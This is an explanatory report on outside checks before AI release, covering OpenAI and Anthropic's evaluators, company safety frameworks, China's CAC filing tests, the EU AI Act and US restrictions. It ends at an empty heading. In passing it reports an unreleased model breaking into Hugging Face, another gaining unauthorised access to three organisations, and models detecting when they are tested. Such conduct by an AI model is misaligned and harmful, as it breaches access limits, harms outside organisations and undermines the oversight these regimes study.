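OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope on questions about alignment, safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI has set rules for them on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes.

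| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, tools and processes, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its own results | The assessors publish independently |
| Company's power over the text | Can require redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
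| Evaluator's power over a release | None | None |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI's version falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would discourage employees who want to report something awkward. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

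METR's arrangement has already produced a large report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it for themselves. This matters more than usual because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

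The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

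Gyges's criticism is partly fair. Anthropic can dismiss its outside evaluator, though it would have to do so publicly, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The worry about money is weaker because METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though it does accept free access and usage credits from the companies. The essay also appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, so Gyges could not account for the limits on Anthropic's veto. Even with those limits, METR can only warn people about a release.

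### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Companies have also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, according to Anthropic's description. A pledge to partner leaves the most important terms open. METR's six staff with desks at Anthropic would satisfy it, but presumably so would a contractor with a week of ordinary access and no right to publish. It also doesn't oblige companies to wait for an evaluator's approval before release.

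Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be useful, since the July break-in at OpenAI involved weaknesses that other laboratories may well share. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each company presumably decides when testing is appropriate.

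Neither document requires a developer to hold back a model that does badly in a test.

### Scores for the written frameworks

A company's safety framework is the closest thing it has to a written release rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

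Nearly all the companies lacked a stated numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, a defined capability level at which they would pause development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The missing risk limit is the most serious of these large gaps for a release gate, because it leaves test results without a pass mark.

The exercise graded documents, and a company can act better or worse than its documents require. OpenAI acted better when it paused in August and September, if it had no published trigger that required it to stop.

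OpenAI's documents have changed considerably since the scoring. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under Californian and EU law. The framework covers released models and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, some models that only staff use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The September guidelines on safety documentation and the November account of the three stages came after that. The new material covers internal use and stopping a run much more fully than the old. It does less to address the first gap, because "sufficiently minimized" still has no numerical definition.

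### Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits

Any company that holds a model back has to worry that a rival won't do the same. OpenAI had promised proposals on this problem in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put one forward. Under their proposal, laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were enough for the next step. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

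A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the next four words of a discharge summary. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

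The measure takes little computation, gives a single number, and tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more text. Two companies could compare results if they agreed on the same hidden passages and adjusted for differences in how their models split up words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finding security flaws without making it better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article. A developer could also train a model to predict text slightly worse while keeping nearly all of its useful skills.

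I think Kaplan's other objection is the most damaging. If laboratories agreed to limit perplexity, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit wouldn't constrain them. OpenAI interrupted that kind of training in August and singled it out in its September guidelines. A perplexity limit could slow the better-understood part of training and speed up the part that worries OpenAI more. A set of capability tests would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the usual disputes over pass marks and over models that can detect when they are being tested. The objection doesn't rule out agreed limits, but they need a better measure and many more participants than the two companies that have discussed them so far.

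### Can a company bind itself?

OpenAI sets its own rules and can change them. When it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its changes since July 2026 have mostly made the rules stricter, but it could also relax them. California's S.B. 53 adds a small constraint by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

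A company rarely needs to rewrite a vague release rule. If its leaders decide that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, they can release the model under the existing text without having to publish a justification for a rule change. This makes vague standards a bigger weakness than changeable ones. A numerical pass mark would help with both problems, because managers could not quietly reinterpret it and everyone would notice if they changed it.

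There is still a good case for company gates. They apply to research models that no customer will ever use, including the one that broke into Hugging Face, and few public authorities could have halted a training run within hours of an alert. They are also difficult to dismiss as publicity, because OpenAI has lost money and time to two interruptions to training and a cancelled launch within about six weeks.

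But those decisions set OpenAI back only slightly. It lost eleven days of work in September and had another Astra on the market by November. Nobody yet knows what its managers would do if the alignment tests kept failing for a year while a competitor took their customers. Kolter's committee has the formal power to keep blocking a release in that situation, and no outside evaluator does.

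## China's security assessment and filing requirement

Chinese officials can stop a release, a power that no outside evaluator has at Anthropic or OpenAI. Before a company offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's safety and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Although the Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, the CAC can reject a filing, so the procedure works much like a licence.

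### Who has to file

Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and they took effect that August. In AGORA's English text (2023), Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. A general chatbot presumably qualifies because it can discuss politics with a large audience, while a tool that only designs kitchens might not.

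A company that builds its product on a model that someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration with the local internet office. Two lawyers, 朱 and 吕 (2026), write in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") that companies often give too little thought to whether they can simply plug in a model and launch.

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the scope the same way. A Chinese hospital could therefore use a model to draft discharge summaries for its own doctors without filing anything, but a chatbot for patients on its website would be a public service. A research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face would also fall outside the rules, because no customer used it.

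The Measures don't mention open-weight models. They regulate the use of the technology to provide a service, so a laboratory that only posts a model's parameters for download probably doesn't have to file, though anyone who then runs the model for the mainland public must. A laboratory that also offers its own chatbot must file the chatbot, but nothing in the Measures requires it to withhold the parameters until the filing goes through. This is a serious gap because the release can't be reversed, and it leaves the many users of Chinese models abroad unprotected.

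### From the first form to a filing number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, explains the filing steps. A company gets a form from the provincial internet office, tests its own service and writes up the results. It then submits the form, its safety assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. An applicant for the lighter registration doesn't have to submit the safety assessment.

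The company also gives officials test accounts with and without its added content filter, so they can see both what users would see and what the model produces without the filter. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the CAC's national office reviews the documents and the technology itself, then either issues a filing number or makes the company file again.

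Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city gives companies one-to-one guidance, so applicants elsewhere may wait longer.

Article 17 does not explicitly require the security assessment or filing to happen before launch. It refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Guangzhou guide quotes as allowing ten working days after a service starts. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes a second filing process that has developed alongside that one for large models, and a launch has to wait for this second filing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also interprets Article 17 as requiring an assessment before deployment,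 and the CAC punishes companies that launch without one.

### The pass marks

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to the study of algorithm registers it is the de facto benchmark for large-model filings. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are subject to the tests, are among the organisations that drafted it.

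| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Human reviewers and software check the model's answers separately, and at least 90% must be judged safe in each check. The standard applies this threshold to the model's direct output, before any filter removes the worst answers, so the requirement is stricter than it looks.

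Without the last test, a company could do well on the other two by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, its history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

A chatbot tested with the smallest permitted samples would pass with the following results. Human reviewers rate 930 of its 1,000 answers acceptable, and software rates 940 acceptable. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%).

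The second chatbot is more cautious. It scores 980 and 985 on the safety of its answers and refuses 299 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer. That is 8%, and the limit is 5%, so it fails despite having the safer answers. Its developer would have to make it less timid and apply again. (The first chatbot would still have to satisfy the rest of the standard, which covers training data, privacy and complaints, among other things.)

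A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough for a 90% pass mark, since a model that gave acceptable answers only 85% of the time would have almost no chance of passing by luck. But a single overall mark can hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. For some risks, the standard requires only 20 questions in the bank. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those 20, and a model could get all ten wrong and still score 99%.

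Companies also build their own question banks. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, which encourages companies to train the model specifically to pass the test. The officials' own tests can correct for this if they use different questions.

### Launching without a filing

Under Article 21, the authorities can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Other laws may add penalties. Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service based abroad, which in practice means blocking it.

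新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two relevant cases that the CAC published in September. In the first, a company in Sichuan ran an AI chat and image service inside WeChat without assessing its safety or labelling its output as AI-generated. Officials ordered the company to take the service down. In the second, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several existing models, also without an assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to fix the problem and discipline the people responsible.

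A warning is a mild penalty for skipping a compulsory filing, and app stores may be a stronger deterrent. Huawei's store now checks whether generative AI apps have a filing, according to 新华社's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report on an enforcement campaign that began in April. Services already online must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a store or a customer can look it up.

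In its first phase, the campaign took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Failure to file was one of the campaign's targets, so some products had evidently reached the public without the required filing. The total also includes other violations, such as missing labels.

### What the 31 risks leave out

The standard groups its 31 risks under five headings. Eight risks are violations of "socialist core values", which include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred. Nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as defamation, and two kinds of poor answer in sensitive fields such as medicine.

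The question banks give priority to the 17 risks under the first two headings. Each of these needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, while each of the other 14 risks needs only 20. The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only those 17. Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk under "socialist core values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

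None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The tests might still catch some dangerous answers, such as instructions for a bomb, which could count as promoting terrorism or as content that other laws prohibit. But they only measure whether a model gives bad answers to questions, and nobody has to spend days finding out what the model could do with expert help, as Anthropic did with viruses and rare earths. A model that could find new security holes in well-defended systems might pass easily. Adding a few questions about biological weapons wouldn't solve this, because a 90% pass mark would allow too many failures.

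For medical information services, the standard covers answers that grossly contradict scientific knowledge or fail to help the user. The hospital's problem, a fluent and mostly accurate summary that leaves out one allergy, fits neither description well.

The regime is also much better suited to chatbots than to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that it covers AI outputs more completely than any other regime compared, and gives it a score of 3 for outputs, 0 for agents and 1 for the actions an AI system takes.

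The cyber bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security inspected filed and registered services during 2026. It found that most operators still concentrate on stopping the model from saying the wrong thing and lack verifiable control over how its outputs and data are used, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). Some had bought security equipment and left it idle. The bureau stressed that filing is an admission procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. It also warned companies that build on a filed model that they remain responsible for their own assessments.

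*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing assessments provide a foundation for covering catastrophic risks too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. This World Internet Conference report has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, but it does not represent government policy. It describes catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood.

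The existing offices, forms and test accounts are an advantage over starting from nothing. But the internet offices would need specialists in fields such as biology and hacking, and each test would take much longer. The rules would also have to cover open-weight releases and internal use.

### A compulsory gate and a growing industry

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a national filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were new in September and October.

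MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. The CAC therefore added 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The industry is also large. Beijing's leading models alone had 1.4 billion registered users by January, and its main AI companies were handling 746 million requests a day, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

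This is good evidence against the strongest objection to compulsory gates, that they would cripple an AI industry, but weaker evidence that they do little harm. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the rule, and the CAC's notice includes the number of services that passed but not the number that failed or gave up. A two-month delay also hurts a start-up with one product more than it hurts Alibaba.

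The gate can handle so many services partly because its question-and-answer tests are fairly quick to run. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much slower, although only a small number of frontier models would need them. China's filing counts are therefore weak evidence of how long a gate for catastrophic risk would delay each release.

Frequent updates also make official review difficult. The standard calls for companies to reassess a model themselves after an important update. In September and October, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing. Companies may be filing some updated models as new services, but many updates probably reach the public without a new official review. CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

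The political objection to copying China's gate is stronger than the economic one. Officials can refuse a service because its answers harm "the national image", a category broad enough to cover truthful criticism of the government. A democracy could limit its gate to dangerous capabilities and let companies appeal to a court, but those limits would have to hold when a later government wanted to block a model because of its answers.

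## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves its strictest pre-sale check for systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications. The vendor of such a "high-risk" system must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they can release a model without anyone's permission. Unlike in China, a company can also launch a chatbot without first filing it with a government office.

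The duties on general-purpose models already apply, but the high-risk rules do not. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

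| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses |
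| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

### A hiring tool on its way to market

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk uses of AI. From December 2027, a vendor that uses a language model to build a tool for ranking job applicants by their CVs will have to assess and reduce the tool's risks before selling it, and use data good enough to limit discrimination. The tool will have to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. The vendor will also have to write detailed technical documentation and give employers clear information about the tool.

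A sensible test would use 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's sex. If the tool's ranking changed in 30 of the pairs, the vendor would have to decide whether 3% is acceptable and defend that decision in its documentation, because the Act has no numerical pass mark of the kind China uses.

The vendor also depends on a model that somebody else trained. The Omnibus requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to provide the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. A small vendor would probably struggle to get such an agreement from a large laboratory whose model it had downloaded.

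The vendor of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself, which *Article 43* of the Act calls "internal control". The vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. After entering the tool in an EU database, the vendor can start selling it.

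No outsider has to examine the hiring tool during this process. An employer who sees the CE mark therefore knows only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant. The declaration still has some value, because authorities can ask for the documentation later and punish a vendor whose tool falls short. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring tools and similar systems without a new act of parliament, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough assessors.

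A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This could burden vendors of language-model products, because replacing the underlying model may well count as a substantial modification, and developers release new models every few months. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the vendor planned and documented the changes in advance.

### When an outside body must check

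A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products independently. The AI Act requires one in two main situations.

The first is biometrics, which includes systems that recognise faces or emotions. A vendor can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the official European standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. If these don't exist, or it has followed only part of them, a notified body must examine the vendor's documentation and quality management.

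The other situation arises when a product already needs outside assessment under other EU law. If the hospital's vendor added dosing advice to its discharge-summary tool, the software would probably count as a medical device that a notified body must assess. That body would check the tool against the AI Act's requirements at the same time, including accuracy, so it would have to consider how often the tool misses an allergy. A tool that only drafts summaries might not count as a medical device and could then avoid the assessment.

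Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following standards. The Omnibus keeps this option, but only for manufacturers that also follow standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The assessors are not ready either. One reason the Omnibus gives for postponing the rules is that national authorities and assessment frameworks were set up late. Neither the Omnibus nor the Commission's overview of the Act states how many notified bodies have been designated so far. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

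As a stopgap, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But the Omnibus describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for products begin. Applications will also have to specify technologies, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging types such as agents, so a body that assesses X-ray software may also have to show that it understands language models.

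### Certification before the standards existed

Companies can choose whether to follow the official standards, called harmonised standards. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission checks that the standard accurately reflects the law before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

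In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of the Commission's page. The two organisations missed the August 2025 deadline.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that it gained legal effect on 14 October, and it appears to be the only standard that has. It can help the vendor of the hiring tool organise its checks and responsibilities, but it doesn't provide a method for testing whether the tool ranks women lower than men.

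Critics objected that the EU had ordered companies to prove compliance before settling what counted as proof. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, accepted much of this criticism in 2025. adamleonsmith, a newsletter on AI standards, quotes her as wanting standards and guidelines in place before the rules applied. The objection is strongest for biometrics, because a vendor without standards to follow must use a notified body. Late standards would have sent more vendors to notified bodies, which were also running late.

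The EU has in practice accepted that vendors need standards to comply with the AI Act. The Commission described standards as "decisive for legal certainty", and the EU moved the dates largely because they were missing. Legally, vendors can comply without them, because the requirements are in the Act and compliance can be demonstrated in other ways. This is workable for the hiring tool, whose vendor could run the test with paired CVs now.

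The Commission's November 2025 proposal, published by the Council of the EU, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because companies can plan for a fixed date and nobody can delay the rules by writing standards slowly. But with fixed dates, the same objection could return in a year if most of the ten areas still have no standard.

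Because these standards do so much to define a legal duty, it matters who writes them. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations work more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The delay has a lasting drawback, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Products built on language models change so often that many will lose the exemption quickly, though a vendor could put off a useful improvement to keep it.

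### Frontier models: duties without a permit

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion word fragments would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion fragments would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

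The Commission can also designate a smaller model. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a general-purpose model with systemic risk. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of all general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. CSIS points out that the Act does not require third-party evaluation.

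The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits to proceed with a model only if the risk meets them. It also sends a report on the model's safety, around the time of release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code therefore turns a company's release policy into a commitment that an authority can examine, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

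Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined. The European Commission reports that most relevant developers have signed. A developer that hasn't signed has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. Signing doesn't prove compliance, since the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity.

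Some of the Code's commitments are still open to interpretation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report published more than a year after the Code, is entirely about one of them, Commitment 8. It requires companies to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules could make it harder for managers to deny a safety team resources before a launch, but they don't give the team a veto.

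### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

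These powers are considerable, but the Office has to decide to use them. A developer that has met its duties can launch without waiting for the Office to respond. Withdrawal also comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Staffing is another limit. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources" but sets no number.

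Until August, the AI Office relied on informal talks with developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received them, and the Commission confirmed this publicly on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish report from TIC's en la Web, describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

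The Office was already under pressure when it sent these requests. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, 高雅 reported. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

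The Office also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Reported enforcement against general-purpose models has so far consisted of such questions, with no fines or withdrawals.

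Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because its duties depend largely on a model being placed on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased research model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not discuss which versions were available in the EU. If the sceptics are right, the Office's power to recall a model would be useless against one that causes damage while still in the laboratory.

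The Commission also wants more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, and expects to have it by 2027. Developers would still not have to wait for the results unless the Office used its powers to stop a release or legislators changed the Act.

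## The US government's restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and an order President Trump signed at the start of June 2026 expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

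### From Mythos Preview to the order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic alone imposed this restriction, and it was useful only briefly because other developers were catching up. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper.

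Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes this version as scaled back, with a government review of up to 30 days instead of 90. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two texts nearly identical, so the shorter review was probably the main concession.

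### How a model becomes "covered"

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models", but developers cannot tell from its text whether a model is covered. It requires officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department is only consulted, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government.

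The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so the restrictions would presumably not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

Classifying the test questions makes sense because secret questions are harder to train for. The case for classifying the threshold is weaker, though publishing it might show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres already have staff with security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money.

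The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days run before the release to those partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get a model well over 30 days after the government does.

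Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading that part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the bar covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law and gives companies no new right to sue. Even without Section 3(c), an essay in Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without either citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The order cites no existing statute, but the Commerce Department cited one ten days later.

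### The letter of 12 June

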